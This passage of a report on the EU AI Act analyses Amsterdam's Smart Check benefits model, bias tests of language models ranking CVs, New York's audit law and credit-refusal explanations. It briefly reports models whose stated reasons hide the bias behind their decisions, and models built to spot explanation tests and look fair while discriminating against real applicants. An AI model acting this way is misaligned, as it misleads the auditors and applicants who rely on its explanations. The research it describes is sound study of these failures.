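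| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Non-Western | 0.86 | 1.26 |

With these weights, 56% of each group counts as investigation-worthy. An input that helped the model mainly because it tracked nationality becomes much less useful, so the fitted model relies on it less. The city adjusted its weights in the same directions.

By the city's metric, this worked, as Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. According to the register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics".

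But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened as well. The city missed this because its bias analysis didn't cover whether applicants had children.

### The pilot

The live pilot began in the spring or early summer of 2023 (accounts differ) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. According to Lighthouse, it also flagged more people for investigation than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

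Lighthouse attributes the extra investigations to the cut-off of 0.56, which was too low for ordinary applicants because more than half of the cases in the model's training data were investigation-worthy. The city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but it may be due to distribution shift, meaning that the new applicants differed from the old ones.

Some of the reversal may also have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. The 95% margin of error would be about 3.6 points either way, so there might be no real gap. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the gap would be 6.6 points with a margin of 4.6, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

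The city's summary, on its research platform openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable to the model. It reports that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The summary gives no figures, and Lighthouse's figures do not fit its claim about performance. However, Lighthouse depended on officials to run its tests, and the officials could not reproduce all of their own earlier results. Given the sample size, it is defensible to call the bias analysis inconclusive.

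The project team wanted to test for about another year, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

According to the city, the alderman stopped the project because nobody could rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No test on a sample of applicants could have done that. A larger pilot would have narrowed the margins of error, but the city would still have had to decide how large a gap between groups it would accept, and it had never set a figure.

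The city went back to using caseworkers, who had not met the condition either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a decision, because the caseworkers' process had its own biases. The city has promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times.

### What discrimination means in EU law

EU law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. It need not be intentional, as Meding (2025) notes in *It's complicated*, an analysis of the AI Act's non-discrimination rules. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

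Smart Check did not use nationality or ethnic origin, so its gaps raise the question of indirect discrimination. The number of addresses on file, for example, could count against migrants, as could the years at one address in the loan model. A court would probably accept that paying benefits correctly is a legitimate aim. It would then ask whether counting addresses helps to find errors, whether another input would work nearly as well with less effect on migrants, and whether the gain justifies the burden.

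A fairness metric can show that a group is at a disadvantage, and without the city's tests nobody would have known which groups to worry about. But it can't show whether the disadvantage is justified. A gap of four points might be lawful if it came from applicants' assets, which help determine whether they are entitled to benefits, and unlawful if it came from the number of times they had moved. Meding writes that fundamental rights are neither absolute nor quantifiable, and that courts weigh them against other rights case by case.

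Bias is even harder to measure across combinations of characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave a model unfair to migrant women. Lawyers call this intersectional discrimination, and Meding considers it an open question whether the EU's Court of Justice recognises it as a separate category. Four yes-or-no characteristics make 16 subgroups, with an average of 100 people each in a pilot of 1,600. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of a subgroup that size, the margin of error would be seven percentage points either way, so the pilot would often miss the kind of bias de Zwart described.

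### What Article 10 would have required

A system like Smart Check would probably be high-risk under the Act, because Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits. Amsterdam would be both provider and deployer because it built and used the system.

Davenport's slides quote the most relevant parts of Article 10. Providers must examine their training and test data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This could have happened in Amsterdam if the city had retrained the model on the investigations it had triggered, since investigators would have found errors mostly among the kinds of people the model flagged. Providers must also take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they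 find. Their data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

Amsterdam looked for bias and took measures against it, so it might well have met the first two duties. It would have had more trouble with the requirement for representative data, because its training cases differed from its ordinary applicants. That requirement in Article 10 might have helped, because it would have given an authority a reason to object before the pilot.

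Article 10 would not have helped the city choose between its metrics. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act for containing no quantifiable fairness metric and propose a public dashboard that shows several for each system. This would make unflattering results harder to hide and might discourage what Meding calls "fairness hacking", in which a company picks whichever metric makes its model look fair. But someone would still have to decide which metric mattered.

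### Using sensitive data to find bias

Amsterdam could measure gaps by nationality, because data protection law does not give it the special protection it gives ethnic origin. But nationality is a poor substitute for ethnic origin. A Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco counts as Dutch, and the children of migrants were among the main victims of the child care scandal.

The 2026 amendment moved the permission to use specially protected data from Article 10(5) to the new Article 4a. The two tests that Davenport's group had found hard to standardise are still there: the use must be "strictly necessary", and other data must not be able to do the job effectively. The European Union's text also sets these conditions for providers of high-risk systems:

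- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects it with current security methods, including pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives the data or gets access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
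- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The same conditions apply to the deployers and other providers who gained the permission in 2026, but the amendment explicitly does not oblige them to look for bias. A city that bought a model like Smart Check would therefore be allowed to test it with such data, but this article could not require it to. According to a recital, the permission applies before the high-risk rules do so that providers can prepare for them.

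The ban on outside access makes independent audits harder, though Lighthouse's arrangement, in which the records never left the city, suggests a way around it. The deletion rule could be a bigger problem. Amsterdam believed it had corrected the bias in its model, but a new bias appeared in the pilot. A provider that had deleted its data on ethnic origin after the correction would have had to collect it again to detect the new bias. Perhaps authorities will treat a bias as corrected only once the model has been shown to be fair in use, but the Act doesn't make that clear.

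### Bias that the provider does not want

The Act sets no metric, so the draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, matters a good deal. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the draft, dates the English version to November 2026. The draft covers bias in data and bias from an algorithm's design. According to the summary, this includes any bias that the provider and the deployer do not want, judged by "their specification" of the system.

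Under that wording, whether a bias is unwanted depends at least partly on what the organisation specified beforehand. Amsterdam had specified equal shares of wrongful flags across groups and corrected the shares by nationality. Its analysis did not cover the growing gap for parents, so under this definition the city could have overlooked that gap and still followed its own specification. The word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of unwanted bias, and the draft ties its definition to the AI Act, which refers to discrimination prohibited by law. But the summary does not mention the people the system is used on.

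The drafters' difficulty is understandable. Davis and Schmidt (2025) argue in *Standardised bias?* that a standard on bias risks being either too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the many uses of AI. They also doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle such questions, and think that people with opposing interests may be unable to agree. Leaving the specification to the provider and deployer avoids the problem, but it gives the choice to the organisations that the standard is supposed to hold to account.

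### Letting the people affected choose

A city could instead choose its fairness metric openly, together with the people the model will assess. The mathematics requires only that the city make a choice, and elected councils regularly choose between competing goods. Some researchers on algorithmic fairness also think the people most affected should have a greater say.

Amsterdam did some of this. In the autumn of 2021, the team presented Smart Check's purpose, data and bias analysis to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. It objected to inputs such as year of birth and to the lack of democratic control. It also argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

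Low base rates do support that last argument. If 30 of 1,000 applicants are committing fraud, a model that finds 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else catches 18 people and flags 97 innocent people for investigation. The city could answer that it was looking for all serious errors, which are more common than fraud.

The city removed age and some other inputs and continued the project. It had chosen the metric itself, and the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work. Amsterdam's experience is therefore weak evidence on whether those affected could agree on a metric. It does show that they may want to discuss whether the city should use such a model at all, which was the Participation Council's main question and which choosing a fairness metric cannot settle. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever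 have supported Smart Check. If he was right, a consultation only about metrics would have missed the council's main objection.

The members did not think the caseworkers were fair either. When reporters asked Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, about discrimination in the existing system, she said the council had always called it discriminatory.

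## Non-discrimination: language models that rank job applicants

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on its own records, so it could count the cases in each group and reweight them. Amazon also trained a CV-screening model on its own records, but abandoned it because it disadvantaged women. The model had learned from a history of hiring mostly men, as Leininger, Veit and colleagues recount in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026). A company that builds a hiring tool on a large language model usually cannot inspect the training data, because it sends its prompt and the CVs to a model that another company trained.

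Recruitment is normally a high-risk use, so the duty in Article 10 to examine data for bias applies to a language model that ranks job applicants. For systems developed without training a model, the article covers only the test data. It is unclear whether this applies to a company that only writes prompts for someone else's model. If it does, the company has to examine the CVs it tests with but not the data used to train the model. An employer can also become a provider without realising it, because the Act gives that role to anyone who repurposes a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk use. This could include a firm that pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks for a ranking.

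The bias is also harder to measure. Smart Check scored each application separately with the same formula. A language model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt, the job advert and the other CVs in the same request, so a provider has to test the whole tool, not just the model.

### Swapping the names

Most experiments use a method from labour economics in which researchers send out identical CVs under different names and compare the responses. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this method to 14 language models. The study used 6,006 American job adverts with four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. The model answered yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant.

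Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. In the field experiment that the researchers copied, large American employers favoured White names by 1.6 points. A second comparison, with 48,048 pairs, did the same for men and women. Some of the results (positive numbers favour White or male applicants):

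| Model | Released | White minus Black | Men minus women | Black–White pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (may be chance) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 (may be chance) | −0.68 | 11.7% |
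| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (may be chance) | +0.11 (may be chance) | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

The only 2023 model tested favoured White and male applicants. None of the later models clearly did, and most slightly favoured Black and female applicants. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' training against bias overcorrected at first and then improved, but they did not test this.

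GPT-oss-120b treated the two groups almost equally on average, but the last column shows that in nearly 12% of pairs it accepted one applicant and rejected the other. Some of these differences may come from the particular names used and have nothing to do with race. Still, a provider that reported only the average gap could call this model unbiased even though changing the name often changed the decision.

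### Adding a real employer

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked whether models that pass simple fairness tests stay fair in more realistic ones. They used 111 real CVs from information technology, varied the names and pronouns, and put one of four instructions against discrimination in every prompt. In the simple tests, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

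The researchers then added a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from about 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning removed the gaps in these commercial models, but they came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants. For that last test, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The largest gaps reached 12 points, and whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Deleting the language about diversity that came from Meta's page made little difference.

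The models' acceptance rates may explain part of the change. In the simple tests, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants, which left few chances to treat two people differently. With the company details, they accepted 40% to 83%. Real employers usually reject most applicants, so a test in which nearly everyone passes is a poor guide to how a tool will treat applicants in practice.

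The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. The researchers looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either in its reasoning. In one case, it accepted a military IT specialist's CV under the name Tamika Williams but rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, partly because of its outdated format and the applicant's lack of experience at technology companies. A recruiter who checked only one of these decisions would probably have found it reasonable.

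Karvonen and Marks also found a way to reduce the bias inside the model. They averaged the model's internal numbers over texts about White people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u*, and the midpoint between the groups along it is a number *b*. While the model reads a CV, the method replaces each internal state *v* with

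v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

which gives every applicant the same value, *b*, along that direction. They did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below one, at a cost of 0.1 to 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. But this only works for someone who can change the model's internal numbers. A provider that rents a closed model over the internet cannot, so it may have a duty to correct a bias that only the model's developer can remove.

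### Whether newer models do the same

For American names and yes-or-no decisions, the direction of the gaps has mostly stayed the same in models released up to April 2026. Gao and colleagues measured smaller gaps, at most 3 points for race and 6 for gender. But their prompts didn't describe company culture or limit the number of places, so their results don't show that the larger effect has gone away.

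Which gender a model favours can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models 2,484 CVs, in versions for two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked what salary each applicant should expect. Every model gave men higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini's average estimate was $899 higher for men, yet it favoured women by almost two points in the yes-or-no test. An employer that used it for both decisions could therefore invite more women but offer them lower salaries. The salary experiment also varied adjectives by gender, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

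A precise job description may reduce bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports little or no average bias between groups in India when current open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, matched CVs against a clear job description. Of the two American experiments, one gave the models only the firm, job title, place and date, and the other mostly lacked detailed descriptions. Vague adverts may let an applicant's identity influence the ranking more, but nobody has shown this by varying the advert alone.

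### What a CV reveals without the name

Removing names may not prevent discrimination, because other details can act as proxies that indirectly reveal a person's group, as postcodes could have done in Amsterdam. A career gap, for example, can suggest that the applicant is a woman. Karvonen and Marks found that open models favoured applicants who belonged to alumni groups of historically Black colleges, even when the applications had no names.

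In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested this more fully in Singapore. They wrote 100 nameless CVs and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. Models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone, but needed more kinds of detail to identify gender. One model's score for recognising gender, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 with languages only to 0.77 with activities added and 0.98 with all four.

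The same details affected the decisions. When 18 models compared each variant with the original CV, the best- and worst-placed groups were 6.5 points apart on average. Chinese men did best. Indian applicants did worst in this test, and Malay women did worst in a second test that used scores. Some of the details could matter for a job, since a robotics club may suggest technical interest. But when only the stated language differed and no job required that language, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested. Asking the models for reasons widened the gaps slightly on average.

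This bias favours the majority group, unlike the bias in the American name tests. Developers may have trained their models not to penalise Black or female names without changing how they rank CVs that mention a mosque or fluency in Tamil. But the Singapore CVs used deliberately obvious stereotypes, so the size of the effect on ordinary CVs is uncertain.

The wording of a CV can reveal an applicant's gender even after the name is removed. Leininger and colleagues had language models write German CVs from 30 real profiles under 40 names, then removed the names and made gendered job titles neutral. A simple program could still tell whether the original name was male or female for 83% of the CVs written by ChatGPT and 88% of those written by Gemini, compared with 50% by guessing. The main clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women.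 The text showed hardly any trace of whether the name was Turkish or German. Many applicants now give a chatbot their name when they use it to write a CV, so their CVs may contain such clues, but the researchers did not test whether the clues would affect a hiring model's decisions.

A provider could delete hobbies and languages as well, but some jobs require language skills, and every deletion removes information about the applicant's abilities. The provider also cannot tell whether the deletions worked unless it tests results by group.

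### New York's audit law

New York City has required such tests since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting explains in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit reports an impact ratio for each group, which is the share of its members that the tool selects divided by the share for the group selected most often. If the tool gives scores, the ratio uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, but not by age or disability.

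The law sets no numerical threshold for discrimination. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' acceptance rates as a warning sign in hiring. By that rule, Llama-3.1-8B would pass on race. It accepted about 42% of applicants, with a gap of 3 points between racial groups, so the ratio is roughly 40.5 / 43.5, or 0.93. Claude 3 Haiku would narrowly fail on gender, because it accepted about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79.

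Those ratios come from identical CVs. Real applicants also differ in experience and qualifications, so the tool may not be the cause of a low ratio in an actual audit, and a good ratio can hide unequal treatment of equally qualified people. Name swaps avoid this problem but miss discrimination through proxies, so an auditor would need both kinds of test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law doesn't settle how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. An employer may also exclude some historical data if it discloses the exclusion.

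Enforcement has been weak. Lucas Wright and colleagues titled their 2024 study of the law *Null Compliance*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). When an employer hasn't published an audit, an outsider can't easily tell whether it is breaking the law or simply doesn't use such a tool.

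The EU could have the same problem. Under Article 26, employers must tell applicants when they use a high-risk system, but applicants who are not told will rarely know to complain. Companies also judge for themselves whether their tool is high-risk. The Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, but not tools that profile people, which CV-ranking tools normally do.

Other parts of New York's experience are less relevant to the EU. The AI Act does not require a yearly independent audit of a hiring tool or a published ratio, so outsiders will have even less to check. But it puts duties on the company that built the tool as well as on the employer, and it lets authorities demand technical documents. Enforcement could therefore be stronger than in New York if authorities have enough staff to use these powers.

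### Regulating bias and judging discrimination

In the student law paper *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the Act regulates bias but not discrimination. The EU based the Act mainly on its power to harmonise the internal market and therefore used the tools of product-safety law, which work best on technical properties such as bias, in the sense of systematic statistical error. Discrimination depends on a legal judgement about whether unequal treatment is justified, and no article of the Act makes that judgement. A system could meet every requirement of the Act and still discriminate, and a court would have to apply the older equality laws.

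The hiring experiments mostly support her. A provider could test a tool, find no gap and document this properly, and the tool could still treat applicants unequally once an employer added its own company description. The separation isn't complete, however. The search for bias under Article 10 covers unlawful discrimination, so providers have to consider the older law before they sell a tool.

Under older law, someone also has to bring a case. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software, must face a class action by applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex and age. In the EU, a claimant must present facts that suggest discrimination before the employer has to justify itself. Deman doubts that applicants can get those facts. They can ask for an explanation under Article 86, but technical documents are usually confidential, and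 the right to demand them belongs to authorities. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed directive to help claimants obtain evidence. An explanation that repeats the model's stated reasons may also contain no trace of discrimination, as Claude's reasoning about Todd Baker suggests.

Her other main claim is that the Act has a gap for "emergent bias", by which she means bias that arises when several AI systems interact. She accepts that the Act deals with feedback loops and with people who trust a system too much. Emergent bias could plausibly occur in hiring. An applicant's chatbot might write *Fachkraft* because she is a woman, and the employer's model might rank that word slightly lower. Each company could test its own system and find nothing wrong.

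The Act covers more of this than she acknowledges. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. The definition of foreseeable misuse, which she quotes, also mentions such interaction, and Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks of that misuse. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and, if they control the input data, make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

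These duties would still be hard to carry out. The employer can see the CVs but not which chatbot wrote them. The provider depends largely on employers for data, and few of them know their applicants' ethnic origin or, under Article 4a, have to find out. Private employers also don't normally have to assess effects on fundamental rights, which Article 27 requires of public bodies. The monitoring only checks whether a system still meets the Act's requirements, so a provider that found women doing three points worse after a year of use would again have to decide for itself how large a gap to allow.

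## Transparency: explaining a refused credit application

Rejected applicants already have some right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. People subject to a fully automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means, in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month.

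### The phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that anything further was a trade secret. The score it did show her suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the result that led to the refusal.

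An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the decision because it thought the agency had already explained enough. CK challenged the refusal in court, and that court asked an expert what the agency had to tell her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency also had to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

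The Court of Justice took a different approach and held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, clear enough for her to understand which data the agency had used and how. A complex formula alone would not be enough, nor would a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain its model even if the model is complex. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

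The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that wants to keep a trade secret from an applicant must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. An Austrian rule that generally put trade secrets first was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar question.

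The case builds on a December 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to do business with someone.

The Court thus interpreted a "meaningful" explanation as one meant to let people understand a decision well enough to contest it. It didn't say how to measure whether an explanation achieves this.

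### Two more duties in the AI Act

The AI Act adds two duties of its own:

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever makes a fully automated decision, to the person affected | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider, to deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately |
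| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer, to the person affected | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |

Article 86 goes further than the GDPR in that it also covers decisions in which an employee has the last word. But an explanation of the system's "role" could contain little detail. A bank might say only that its model rated the applicant as a high risk and that a loan officer followed the rating.

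The Act's roles also fit credit agencies badly. The phone operator made the decision about CK, but it only received a result from a system that Dun & Bradstreet ran. If receiving a score does not count as using the system, the operator is not a deployer, and it is unclear who would owe CK an explanation under Article 86. The SCHUFA ruling closed a similar gap in the GDPR by treating the score as the decision, but it is uncertain whether courts will read the AI Act the same way.

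Article 13 requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent" but sets no threshold. One possible test would have loan officers look at twenty scored applications, explain what the scores mean and identify which ones look wrong, but someone would have to decide how many correct answers are enough. The draft European standard on transparency might set that number, but StandICT.eu describes the draft as concepts, requirements and guidance that aren't specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to include a pass mark for loan officers.

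In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) found no existing scheme that fully connects the Act's requirements to checks, so they drew up their own. Their checks are either controls, which examine procedures and documents, or tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven checks for human oversight are controls, even though oversight depends on staff understanding the system's output.

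*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes scoring each explanation from 0 to 1, with half the weight on how much of the prediction the explanation accounts for, 30% on whether two explanation methods agree, and 20% on whether similar cases get similar explanations over time. In a fraud detection system that was 98.46% accurate, 23% of decisions had no explanation that reached the required score. That was just under Pathak's 25% limit for the whole system, but the share was 62% in the highest-stakes category.

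This is one researcher's account of one system, and different weights would have given different percentages. Pathak also misreads the law. Article 13 doesn't give individuals a right to explanations and doesn't apply yet, and the Act's entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection. Still, the case shows that an accurate model can be hard to explain where explanations matter most, and that an average can hide this.

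### One refusal, three explanations

The loan model from the first section, with its three inputs (repayments as a percentage of income, missed payments and years at the present address), is small enough to show how explanation methods work. The applicant it refused would spend 30% of his income on repayments, has missed no payments and moved a year ago. His chance of default is 16.8%, above the bank's limit of 15%. Say he earns €2,000 a month, so his repayments would be €600.

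The first method, feature attribution by Shapley values, comes from game theory. It compares him with a reference applicant and divides the difference between their results among the inputs. Take as the reference a typical approved tenant, who spends 20% of her income on repayments, has missed no payments and has lived at her address for two years. Her chance of default is 10.0%. The method turns her into him one input at a time and records each change:

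- If repayments change first, the probability rises from 10.0% to 15.4%, and the change of address then takes it to 16.8%.
- If the address changes first, the probability rises from 10.0% to 10.9%, and the change in repayments then takes it to 16.8%.

The order matters because the model's curve gets steeper as the probability rises towards 50%. The Shapley value of an input is its average contribution over all possible orders:

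φᵢ = (1 / n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of the change in *p* when input *i* switches

Here repayments get 5.7 percentage points and time at the address gets 1.1. Missed payments get nothing because neither person has any.

Now take a typical approved homeowner as the reference. He spends 28% of his income on repayments, has missed no payments and has lived at his address for ten years. The same calculation gives a very different answer:

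| Reference | Reference's chance of default | Repayments | Time at address | Missed payments | Applicant's chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 10.0% | +5.7 | +1.1 | 0 | 16.8% |
| Homeowner | 6.9% | +1.0 | +8.9 | 0 | 16.8% |

The bank could tell the applicant that it refused him mainly because of his repayments, or mainly because he had moved recently. Both statements come from correct calculations on the same model. Software often averages over many reference applicants, but somebody still chooses which ones.

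The second method is a local linear approximation, best known in the version called LIME. The software generates many hypothetical applicants who differ a little from the real one, runs the model on all of them, and fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving the most similar applicants the most weight. For this model, the slopes very close to the applicant are *p*(1 − *p*) times the model's own weights. An extra percentage point of repayments adds 0.7 points to his chance of default, a missed payment adds 11.2, and another year at his address subtracts 1.4.

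Missed payments now come first, although their Shapley value was zero, because Shapley values describe what sets him apart from someone else, while the straight line describes how the model's output responds to small changes in the inputs. The order of the other two inputs depends on the units. If the bank recorded time at the address in months, each extra month would lower the result by only 0.12 points, which is less than an extra percentage point of repayments would add. The line is also only an approximation. One missed payment would actually raise his chance of default by 14.2 points, to 31.0%.

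The third method, a counterfactual, looks for a small change that would have reversed the decision. With an income of €2,200, the applicant's repayments would be 27.3% of his income and his chance of default would be just under 15%. The bank can therefore tell him that he would have been accepted with €200 more income. It could equally say that he would have been accepted if the repayments had been about €55 lower, or if he had lived at his address for 17 months longer.

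### How far to trust an explanation

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement between explanation methods "the disagreement problem". The disagreement would matter less if people could tell which method was right, but the right method depends on what they want to know. Pathak treats agreement between methods as a sign of quality. Strong disagreement is a reason to look closer, but agreement is weaker evidence of quality because two methods can rely on the same misleading reference applicant.

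People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a single, correctly calculated attribution. The applicant might take the zero for missed payments to mean that the model ignores them, and then miss one. A nonlinear model can mislead him more. Suppose the estimated risk rises during the first three years at an address and then falls, ending up lower after ten years than after one. His short stay counts against him in a comparison with the homeowner, so he waits a year before applying again. The model then rates him as a higher risk than before. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues have studied the general problem that attributions can be a poor guide to what a model will do when an input changes.

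LIME's explanations can also vary because it generates made-up applicants at random. Pathak cites work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showing that the same prediction can get noticeably different explanations on different runs. A bank could fix the random numbers so that it always gets the same explanation, but that would still be one of several LIME could have produced.

These weaknesses are more serious when the person who picks the explanation has an interest in the outcome. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues have argued that after-the-fact explanations are therefore weak evidence in a dispute. The bank in the example has a motive to choose the tenant as its reference, because "your repayments are too high" sounds like ordinary prudence, whereas "you moved recently" might lead an immigrant's lawyer to ask about indirect discrimination. The applicant sees only the explanation the bank chose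 and cannot tell that there was another.

A company could even build a model designed to produce misleading explanations. Pathak mentions a demonstration by Slack and colleagues, in which the explanations of biased models looked harmless. This works because methods such as LIME test a model on data about invented people. If the model can distinguish this data from real applications, it can give unbiased results for the invented people while still discriminating against real ones.

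An honest explanation can also fail to reveal discrimination. Kgomosotho (2025), in *Analysing the EU AI Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, warns that the proxies models use for protected characteristics are becoming less obvious to people. An immigrant who learns that the time at his address counted against him can't tell from this whether it also counts against most other immigrants. Finding that out requires comparing groups, as was done in Amsterdam.

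Explanation methods are still useful to a developer who wants to find mistakes, since the developer can try several methods and several reference applicants and has no reason to hide awkward results. For disputes, a regulator could set the reference applicant, for example by requiring every lender to compare rejected applicants with the average approved applicant. That choice would still be somewhat arbitrary, but lenders could no longer choose a reference applicant to get the reason they prefer.

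### What courts have asked for since

Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced the same difficulty on 21 October 2026, when it decided four cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. A man had received a table of the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies over the past year, with a rating for each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. The stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for requests from the same bank, and SCHUFA didn't explain why.

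The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly". The federal judges found these words too vague to enforce. The worked example gives their view some support, because the strongest input can change with the method and the reference.

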